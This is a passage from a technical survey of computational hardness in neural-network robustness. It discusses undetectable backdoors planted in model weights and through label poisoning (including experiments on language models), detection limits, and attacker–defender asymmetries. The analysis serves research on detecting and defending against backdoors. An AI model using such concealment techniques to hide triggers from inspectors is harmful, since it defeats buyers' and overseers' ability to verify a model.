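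Christiano and colleagues accept the objection for their own construction, which they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce. They find it more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers struggle to reverse-engineer them. But the user of an honestly trained network may also have its training data and training record, which might be enough to find a trigger. In their construction, anyone who had the key used to build the function could easily spot the trigger.

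Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves part of the objection for attackers who influence a network only through the labels of some training examples. Such an attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training on the labels installs the rule, the training procedure has learned it from those labels, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If no efficient learner can learn the rule, as with a pseudorandom function, training cannot install it.

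Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. When the key was spread at random over the whole input, both stayed at chance.

The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem, which an attacker can make hard by using rare triggers. The theorem also excludes attackers who write to the weights or choose the random numbers, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and Christiano. Its reasoning implies that another learner with the same data could learn whatever honest training learns from labels. However, honest training also starts from random weights, and this reasoning does not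 cover hardness that comes from those weights.

### Collisions in a random first layer

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show that random weights can supply such hardness. Their theorem covers feedforward networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a matrix A of independent Gaussian entries and outputs m numbers, with m much smaller than n. Training never changes A.
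- The later layers neither shrink nor stretch the distance between two points by much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as brightness levels from 0 to 255.

The theorem is about collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with nearly equal outputs. Every such network has them because the first layer maps a huge number of inputs to a few output numbers. Let z be a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1. If Az is close to zero, then x and x + z collide for every x. For n = 100 and m = 10, there are about 10³⁰ choices of z, and the best one should make all ten numbers in Az about 800 times smaller than their typical size. In general, the factor is about 2^(n/m).

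For m = 1, finding such a z means choosing signs that make a sum of n given numbers nearly zero, which is closely related to the subset-sum problem. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm finds a nonzero list z of small whole numbers that brings Az anywhere near as close to zero as the best choices do. They cite proofs that this assumption holds if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

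Under that assumption, a dishonest trainer can produce the network together with a secret z such that x and x + z collide for every input x. No efficient outsider can find a pair that is nearly as close, even with all the weights. The honest and backdoored networks are also statistically close, so even an examiner with unlimited time can do only slightly better than guessing at telling them apart. The backdoors in the 2022 theorems about random hidden layers are hidden only from efficient examiners.

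#### How strong and how well hidden

Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference between the outputs of the trainer's pairs. Leaving out constants and small factors, they prove a strength of at least

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · D)

where D is the most by which the later layers can distort distances relative to one another. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the formula gives about 10²⁷/D. The theorem allows leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small slope instead of replacing them with 0. With the common slope of 0.01, each layer can distort distances by a factor of 100. Ten such layers reduce the guarantee to about 10⁷.

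The statistical difference between honest and backdoored networks is about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor, or about 0.1 in this example. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an efficient test achieves roughly this advantage by adding up the squares of all the entries of A. For n = 100 and m = 10, planting z lowers the expected total from 1,000 to 990, while the total has a standard deviation of about 45. Someone using the total to guess whether a matrix is backdoored would be right about 54% of the time. But across 400 matrices from the same trainer, the combined total would fall about 4.5 standard deviations below the expected total for honest matrices. The advantage doesn't shrink faster than every inverse polynomial, as cryptographers usually require.

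#### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues planted a vector z in matrices A with n = 100 and compared the size of Az with the smallest that three algorithms found by searching over vectors with entries −1, 0 and 1. One algorithm picks the input whose column in A is shortest. The other two come from earlier work on the problem, and the paper reports the best of 100 runs. On the table's scale, random signs give a size between about 3 and 5.5.

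| m | Planted vector | Shortest column | Earlier algorithm 1 | Earlier algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly 10⁹, but the theorem does not cover most of that gap. The counting argument shows that the best choice of signs in an honest matrix with m = 10 gives about 0.002. A planted value of 10⁻¹⁰ almost never occurs by chance, so an examiner with unlimited time could recognise the backdoored matrix. They acknowledge that statistical closeness fails for such tiny values, and suggest that only inefficient tests can tell the difference. If the trainer stayed within the range where closeness holds, the advantage over the best of the three algorithms would be about a factor of 14.

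The history of the Merkle–Hellman cipher is a reason for caution about the tiny values. Shamir exploited a difference between its public keys and random lists, and a matrix with an unnaturally good solution also differs from a random one. The fourth algorithm in the experiments, LLL, searches for short vectors in lattices and helped cryptanalysts solve subset-sum problems in the 1980s. It should recover the planted vector when the planted value is small enough. Bogdanov and colleagues ran it only up to n = 50 and expect rounding errors to make it fail beyond that. More precise arithmetic would reduce these errors, and cryptographers usually judge how hard lattice problems are using stronger algorithms than LLL. The tests are therefore too limited to support much confidence in the figure of 10⁹.

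Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier using these numbers is right about 89% of the time, against at most 84% for purely linear models. This shows that networks under the three conditions can learn something useful. With a backdoor in the first layer, a visibly altered picture of a boot was mapped much closer to the original than another boot was. But the theorem guarantees no advantage here, because the first layer has n = 784 and m = 256, for which the formula gives a strength of about 0.02 even without any distortion. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

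#### What the hardness does to attackers

The hardness assumption is about ordinary random matrices, so it applies to honest networks as much as to backdoored ones. An honest network that meets the three conditions contains collisions that no efficient algorithm can find. This makes it harder for an attacker to, for example, get a copied-image detector to treat two different pictures as the same. The same hardness lets an honest trainer plant a z and reveal it later to prove who trained the network.

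The hardness doesn't protect against ordinary adversarial examples, which are nearly the opposite of collisions. Adding z to an image changes each pixel by one brightness level, and local robustness requires the class to stay the same after such a change. The secret becomes harmful when the trainer adds a large multiple of z, which visibly alters the image but barely changes the output. The limit on stretching restricts what a small perturbation can achieve, but it does so regardless of the attacker's computing power.

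This result partly answers the objection that gradient descent would not produce cryptographic hardness, because an honestly trained network can have such hardness without anyone designing it. But the hardness comes entirely from the random first layer, which the proof requires training to leave unchanged. Most image classifiers train their first layer. They also end with one output per class, usually far fewer numbers than the earlier layers produce, which violates the limit on how much distances can shrink. For this reason, Bogdanov and colleagues tested a network that outputs long lists of numbers rather than classes.

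They also report that the 2022 construction with cosine units has a strength below 1. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor needs changes of only about d^ε for a small ε, where d is the number of inputs, while natural adversarial examples need about √d. But the √d figure comes from geometric arguments about classifiers in general, and an attack on a particular network can succeed with much smaller changes, as the single-step attacks on random ReLU networks do.

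The 2022 theorem still holds, since it concerns only detection and not how much power the key gives, but its consequence for robustness is weaker. If an efficient attack succeeds on backdoored networks, it must succeed about equally often on honest ones, because otherwise running the attack would tell them apart. Honest networks of this kind therefore have adversarial examples that outsiders can find, so the backdoored network looks just like a network that was not robust to begin with.

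### Backdoors in trained image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, backdoor already trained networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Assuming that sparse PCA is hard, they conclude that no efficient algorithm with access to all the weights can tell the backdoored network from a clean reference. The reference is a copy of the trained network with random noise added to the weights of its last layers. They compare against this copy because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces.

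On CIFAR-10, the trigger changed the answer to the attacker's chosen class in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the network, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. Three published detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the network, had an average advantage of 0.12 across the networks and datasets tested, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

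A backdoored network that is indistinguishable from a noisy copy of the original may still be easy to distinguish from the network as trained, and a user could refuse any network whose weights show such noise. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a detector shouldn't reject a network that does its job and has no trigger, and they argue that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original. This is hard to reconcile with the backdoored network's 8-point loss of accuracy. If the copy gives the same answers, it is as accurate as the original, and anyone who knows that accuracy could expose the backdoored network by running a few thousand test images. If the noise causes the loss instead, the copy doesn't give the same answers.

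Bogdanov and colleagues also describe another 2026 paper, in which Marte Eggen and colleagues hide a backdoor in the internal representation of modern classifiers and report that it survives several defences applied after training. Bogdanov and colleagues note that both papers deal with more practical networks than their own paper does, but under different assumptions and without statistical closeness.

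## Arguments for judging attackers and defenders by different standards

Researchers accept theorems about backdoors, which favour attackers, and theorems about signed inputs, which favour defenders, on the same cryptographic assumptions. The critic's charge of a double standard is about NP-hardness. To prove it, the critic would have to find people who weigh the same kind of theorem differently depending on who benefits.

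### Who applies a double standard

Some researchers discount hardness that would protect a network. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* gives a defence no credit for making adversarial examples harder to find, and Mądry and colleagues stopped expecting the attacker's search to be intractable once their experiments went well. Others, such as Gokavarapu and colleagues on exact verification, treat hardness as a real limit when it obstructs the defender. But these are different researchers writing about different problems. Li and colleagues, who call NP-hardness an intrinsic barrier to verification, also point out that an attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed would be an exact verifier, so the same barrier applies to the attacker.

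Several groups instead tend to read hardness results in the defender's favour. Katz and colleagues played down the hardness of the defender's problem, which they were working on themselves. Degwekar and colleagues doubt that hardness will stop people from learning robust classifiers for natural data, and Garg and colleagues hope that hardness will help defenders.

The charge fits Marro and Lombardi best, because they discuss both sides in one paper and use a worst-case theorem about robust training to explain why defences fail. But the broken defences they call consistent with the theorem include detectors, which try to recognise adversarial examples, and purifiers, which try to remove the perturbation before the network sees the image. Both act when an input arrives, whereas the theorem covers only robustness that comes from training. Marro and Lombardi themselves argue that such defences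 can escape the theorem, so it can't explain why these ones failed.

The theorem also had a smaller role at first. In the thesis *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, Marro (2022) attributed the success of attacks to six asymmetries between attackers and defenders, and the abstract mentions the complexity results after them. In the 2023 paper, the theorem is the main explanation, and the attacker's other advantages are described as "additional sources of asymmetry".

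The charge therefore fits one paper fairly well, and some loose citation in several others. People who think attackers and defenders deserve different treatment can still offer serious reasons.

### One success against a universal claim

An attacker who gets one altered image past a classifier has succeeded, and anyone can check this by running the network once. A defender who says that her network is robust makes a claim about every nearby version of every image. If an attack has a 5% chance of working on each image, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 100 images has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

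Marro and Lombardi give a real example, a defence called MagNet that relied on a model of what genuine images look like. The model was sometimes inaccurate, and those errors were enough for Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner to break the defence. They searched for images that the network misclassified and that MagNet mistook for genuine.

An attacker needs only one success, while a defender must rule out every attack. This asymmetry is a good reason to distrust a defence that has survived a few attacks, but it doesn't justify reading the hardness theorem differently for each side. Deciding whether a particular image has an adversarial example is equally hard for both. The attacker's advantage also depends on the goal. Suppose an attack works on 5% of inputs. An attacker who will accept any misclassified image can try it on 100 images, but a fraudster who needs one particular loan application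 approved has one chance and fails 95% of the time. Some defenders, meanwhile, don't need a guarantee for every input. A company that sends doubtful inputs to a person may be content with an estimate of robustness that is right for 99% of images.

### Who chooses the network and the input

Worst-case hardness is a natural measure when an opponent chooses the instance, because the opponent will look for a hard one. Whether an opponent chooses the instance depends on the situation.

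| Situation | Who chooses the network | Who chooses the input |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to fool a deployed classifier | The defender | The attacker, starting from an ordinary image |
| A defender certifies her own network on test images | The defender | Nobody in particular |
| A defender certifies each input as it arrives | The defender | Possibly an attacker |
| A buyer inspects a network that someone else trained | The seller, possibly an attacker | The buyer |

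Someone who buys a trained network has the most reason to worry about worst cases, which is why theorems about backdoors matter to her. A defender who trains her own network has the least, since she can pick one that is easy to verify and the attacker has to accept her choice. This control over the network suggests that worst-case hardness should worry attackers more than defenders, the opposite of the reading the critic complains about.

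Experience tends to support the usual reading. Nobody knows how to train a useful image classifier whose adversarial examples exist but are hard to find, and the attempts that relied on masking gradients failed. Defenders know how to train networks that are easy to verify, but those networks are less accurate.

An opponent's limited computing power also matters. NP-hardness implies that hard instances exist, but not that a dishonest seller can find them. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma that partly closes this gap. If NP problems have no efficient randomized algorithms, then for every fixed efficient algorithm there is an efficient way to generate instances on which it often errs. A seller who knows which efficient verifier the buyer will run can therefore, in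 principle, generate networks that often defeat it. But the instances may depend on the algorithm, so a buyer who switches to another verifier may escape. The theorem applies equally to a fixed efficient attack. A defender could generate networks on which that attack often errs, though the networks might not classify anything useful, and the attacker could switch methods.

### The burden of proof

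Security engineers expect anyone who calls a system secure to show that it is, and Tramèr and colleagues gave a good reason for this custom by circumventing thirteen defences. The costs of error also differ. A bank loses money to fraud if it wrongly trusts a classifier, and pays for extra checks if it wrongly distrusts one.

The custom of doubting security claims should also apply to the claim that a network cannot be verified. Suppose a hospital asks a supplier for certificates on a network that reads X-rays, and the supplier replies that verification is NP-hard. If the hospital accepts this as a reason not to check, the supplier never has to run a verifier that might have finished in minutes. A cautious hospital would ask which verifiers the supplier had tried, on how many images and with what time limit.

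The custom also lets defenders rely on computational difficulty, as online banking does. Cryptographers accept a claim of hardness once it meets certain conditions, so a defender of a neural network could in principle meet them too.

### What successes and failures show

A successful attack is direct evidence against hardness. If an attack finds adversarial examples for 95 of 100 images drawn at random from a test set, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at least 89% of such images. This rules out the claim that attacking this network is hard on average for images of this kind. A verifier that runs out of time on 40 of 100 images does not show that those images are hard to verify, because a better program may settle them, as later programs did with ACAS Xu instances that early ones could not solve.

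The same reasoning applies with the roles exchanged. A verifier that finishes is direct evidence against hardness, and a failed attack shows as little as a verifier timeout. The competition instances that α,β-CROWN solved aren't a random sample, but someone who dismisses the hardness of attack because PGD works should also dismiss the hardness of verification for the networks where verifiers work.

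A high attack success rate on networks with ordinary training is weak evidence of how well attacks work when adversarial examples are rare. On such networks, almost every image has many adversarial examples at the usual radii, and finding one of them is much easier than deciding whether any exist. Comparisons with exact solvers are better evidence for the rare cases, and they also favour the attacker, though only on small networks.

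Failed attempts to solve a problem can be evidence that it is hard. Cryptographers are confident that factoring is hard because decades of attempts to do it efficiently have failed. Such failures count as evidence when many capable people work on one fixed problem and stop making progress. Neural network verification has not reached that stage, because verifiers have improved steadily since 2017.

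### The best theorem available

Marro and Lombardi rely on a worst-case theorem partly because average-case proofs are so hard to obtain. Blanc and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for learning in general, which is naturally an average-case problem because its data are random. On this view, a worst-case theorem gives at least some guidance when nothing better is available.

Research on learning also shows how hardness results can mislead. Many NP-hardness results for learners hold only because the learner must give its answer in a prescribed form. For example, some rules add up a subset of the inputs and check whether the total exceeds a threshold, so every input has a weight of 0 or 1. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant showed that learning such rules is NP-hard if the learner must also output weights of 0 and 1. The task is easy if the learner may output any weights. Marro and Lombardi's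 proof about robust training depends on a similar restriction to 0 and 1 weights.

The same argument would also imply that attacks will fail, since the NP-completeness of attack is the most general theorem available about the attacker's problem, and nobody accepts that conclusion. Better evidence now exists for some cases. Several theorems cover networks with random weights, and researchers can measure small trained networks with exact solvers.

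### Standards from complexity theory

#### Average-case hardness

Levin (1986) observed in *Average Case Complete Problems* that some NP-complete problems are easy on average and others apparently are not, depending on the problem and the probability distribution of its instances. A claim of average-case hardness is therefore always about a problem together with a distribution.

The distribution cannot be completely arbitrary. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that under one distribution, which gives extra weight to inputs with short descriptions, an NP problem that is easy on average is also easy in the worst case. An algorithm's worst input always has a short description, namely "the first input of length n on which this algorithm is slowest". A theory that allowed every distribution would therefore be the same as worst-case theory. The usual solution is to allow only samplable distributions,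 those that an efficient program can generate, and one can argue that every distribution found in nature is samplable.

Average-case theory also distinguishes errorless algorithms, which never give a wrong answer but may take very long on a small share of instances, from heuristic algorithms, which always finish quickly but may be wrong on a small share. Exact verifiers aim to be errorless, and PGD is heuristic. A defender who wants certificates is making a universal claim and needs an errorless algorithm, while an attacker needs only one success and can manage with a heuristic one.

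According to Bogdanov and Trevisan, if any NP problem is hard on average for some samplable distribution, then every NP-hard problem is also hard on average for some samplable distribution, "albeit a very unnatural one". Attacking a neural network is NP-hard, so if cryptography is possible, some efficient program generates networks that are hard to attack and hard to verify exactly. It is unknown whether ordinary training resembles that program.

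Impagliazzo's five worlds cover the possibilities.

| World | What is true there | Consequence for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or fast randomized algorithms solve every NP problem | Attack and exact verification are easy for all networks |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Both are easy for almost all networks that an efficient training program produces |
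| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Some programs generate networks that are hard to attack and verify, but cryptographic backdoors are impossible |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Digital signatures exist, and both the signature defences and the backdoors hidden from queries depend on them |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | As in Minicrypt, with more cryptographic tools available to both sides |

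Software solves many NP problems in practice, but this doesn't show that those problems are easy on average. *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024), a blog post, uses this distinction to explain why we seem to live in both Heuristica, where NP problems are easy on average, and Cryptomania, where public-key cryptography is secure. The two are incompatible because cryptography needs problems that are hard on average. Successful verifiers and attacks are likewise evidence only about the networks that people tried, not evidence that we live in Heuristica.

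#### From the worst case to the average case

For some lattice problems, worst-case hardness does carry over to random instances. Ajtai's random problem consists of a table A of random whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. The task is to find a list z of small whole numbers, not all zero, such that every entry of Az is a multiple of q. A program that solves this problem could also find short vectors in any lattice that someone supplies. In a simplified modern version, the argument runs as follows:

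1. Draw many random vectors and record where each one lands within a cell of the lattice, the region spanned by its basis vectors. If the random vectors are long enough, their positions are spread evenly over the cell, whatever the lattice.
2. Divide each side of the cell into q parts and note which small box each vector landed in. The box numbers form a random table A.
3. Give A to the program. Its answer z says how to combine the vectors so that the corners of their boxes add up to a lattice point.
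4. Combine the original vectors in the same way and correct for their positions inside the boxes. The result is a lattice vector. It is fairly short, because it comes from short vectors and small multipliers.

The program's input is an ordinary random table whichever lattice it was made from, so no lattice can be much harder to solve than a typical table. But the worst-case problem here is only to find approximately shortest vectors. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that problems of this kind lie in both NP and coNP, so they are probably not NP-complete.

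Nobody has a similar reduction for an NP-complete problem, because it would imply that every unsatisfiable formula has short, checkable evidence that it is unsatisfiable, and most complexity theorists doubt that such evidence exists. Suppose that a reduction could decide whether any formula is satisfiable by asking about one random formula, and that 30% of random formulas are satisfiable. If we run it 1,000 times, about 300 of the random formulas should be satisfiable, and someone who wants to convince us of the result can supply a satisfying assignment for each. We can check the assignments, so they cannot fake one. They can withhold some, but if they withhold many, we will notice that far fewer than 300 remain. They can therefore spoil only a small share of the runs, and the majority gives the right answer. The assignments would then be evidence that anyone who knew the 30% figure could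 check.

Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow used this idea for reductions whose queries follow a fixed distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to all reductions that choose their queries in advance and work with any average-case solver. Neither result rules out a reduction that adapts its queries to earlier answers or inspects the solver's code.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, each of them has a worst-case algorithm that takes about 2^(n/log n) steps. For an input of 1,000 bits, ignoring constants, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Goldberg and colleagues prove that improving this to polynomial time is equivalent to finding a particular reduction between two problems about the shortest programs that output a given string. They also prove that no argument can supply this reduction if it would still work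 when all programs could call the same extra subroutine, whatever that subroutine was. So nobody can currently conclude from the NP-hardness of attack that some efficiently generated distribution of networks is hard to attack.

#### Smoothed analysis

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001. The linear programs that defeat the simplex method can force a common version of it to take 2ⁿ − 1 steps for n variables, which is about 10¹⁵ when n is 50. Spielman and Teng let an adversary choose the instance x, added random noise g of size σ, and measured

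the maximum over x of the average over g of T(x + σg)

where T is the running time. With σ = 0 this is the worst case, and when the noise swamps x it is close to an ordinary average. They proved that for one version of the simplex method, the number of steps is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/σ.

The useful test for a network is whether hardness survives noise that the network tolerates anyway, since a defender could add that noise herself and verify the resulting network. Soltanalian proved that hardness can survive noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 in weights between −1 and 1. Engineers often store weights in 8 bits to save memory, which for weights in that range causes rounding errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002, more than four times as large. His proof does not extend to noise of that size.

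#### Named problems and public attempts

Cryptographers usually cannot prove average-case hardness either. Instead, they specify exactly how to generate instances of a given size and invite others to solve them. In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a list of numbers, each the product of two large primes, and offered prizes for factoring them. Researchers factored the 250-digit number in 2020, using about 2,700 core-years of computing. Results like this help users judge the safety margin of the 617-digit keys that are now common.

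Mądry and colleagues did something similar when they invited attacks on their networks, though each newly trained network needs its own test.

### Four questions for a hardness result

These standards suggest four questions to ask about any claim that a problem is hard, whichever side it favours:

1. Who picks the instance? Worst-case hardness is most relevant when an opponent does.
2. Over which distribution of instances is the problem supposed to be hard?
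3. Does the claim say that some hard instance exists, or that nearly all instances are hard?
4. What does the best known algorithm cost at the sizes that people use?

Suppose a company sells a classifier that checks photographs of parcels for damage, and says, "our classifier is safe because attacking it is NP-hard".

The company trained its network for accuracy, not to be hard to attack, and a fraudster chooses which photograph to alter. The hardness theorem also doesn't specify a distribution of networks or inputs, and the networks in its proof compute logical formulas.

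The company has also reversed the order of "some" and "every". Assuming P ≠ NP, the theorem implies that for every efficient algorithm there is some network and some image on which it fails. The company needs one network, its own, on which every efficient algorithm fails for nearly all photographs. NP-hardness cannot establish this, because it describes how running time grows over an infinite family of instances and implies nothing about any single network.

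PGD with 20 random starts and 50 steps needs 1,000 gradient computations. If each takes 10 milliseconds, an attack on one photograph takes 10 seconds. If such attacks usually succeed, the company's claim is false in the sense its customers care about.

A cryptographer might accept a claim in a different form. The company could say that for networks of a stated design, trained by a published program on a published set of photographs, no attack using fewer than 2⁶⁰ gradient computations succeeds on more than 1% of photographs at radius 8/255. At 10 milliseconds each, that many computations would take a million graphics processors about 365 years. The claim might well be wrong, but others could test it.

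### Whether trained networks have a distribution

One objection is that nobody can answer the question about distributions for the networks that matter. A cryptographer can describe how to generate a key in a few lines, but "networks trained on natural data" has no precise mathematical definition, because no formula describes photographs and engineers keep changing the designs, data and settings.

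One reply is that the training program itself defines a samplable distribution, because anyone can run it on a fixed dataset with a new random seed. This is correct, but a finding about one program may not hold for next year's. The reply also doesn't fit Levin's theory, which describes how difficulty grows with input size, because a dataset such as CIFAR-10 has a fixed size. One would instead have to state how much computation a problem takes at particular sizes, as cryptographers do when they recommend key lengths.

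Another reply is to study a simpler distribution that shares some feature with real networks. Bogdanov and colleagues do this with a random first layer. Their result is precise, but all the hardness is in that layer, which training leaves unchanged. They also remark that cryptographic constructions depend on rigid structures such as finite groups, and that looser versions are almost always insecure. If they are right, weights trained on noisy data probably contain little cryptographic hardness, though nobody has proved this.

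A third reply is that researchers can measure how attacks compare with exact solvers by training many networks and drawing images at random, as Marro and Lombardi did for UG100. This method needs no formula for the distribution, but it works only at sizes the solvers can handle.

The objection therefore damages claims of hardness more than claims of easiness. Someone can show that a problem is easy by solving the instances that turn up, without describing mathematically where they come from. Anyone who claims that no efficient algorithm could solve the problem has to specify which instances they mean. This applies equally to a defender who claims protection and to one who says that verification is infeasible.
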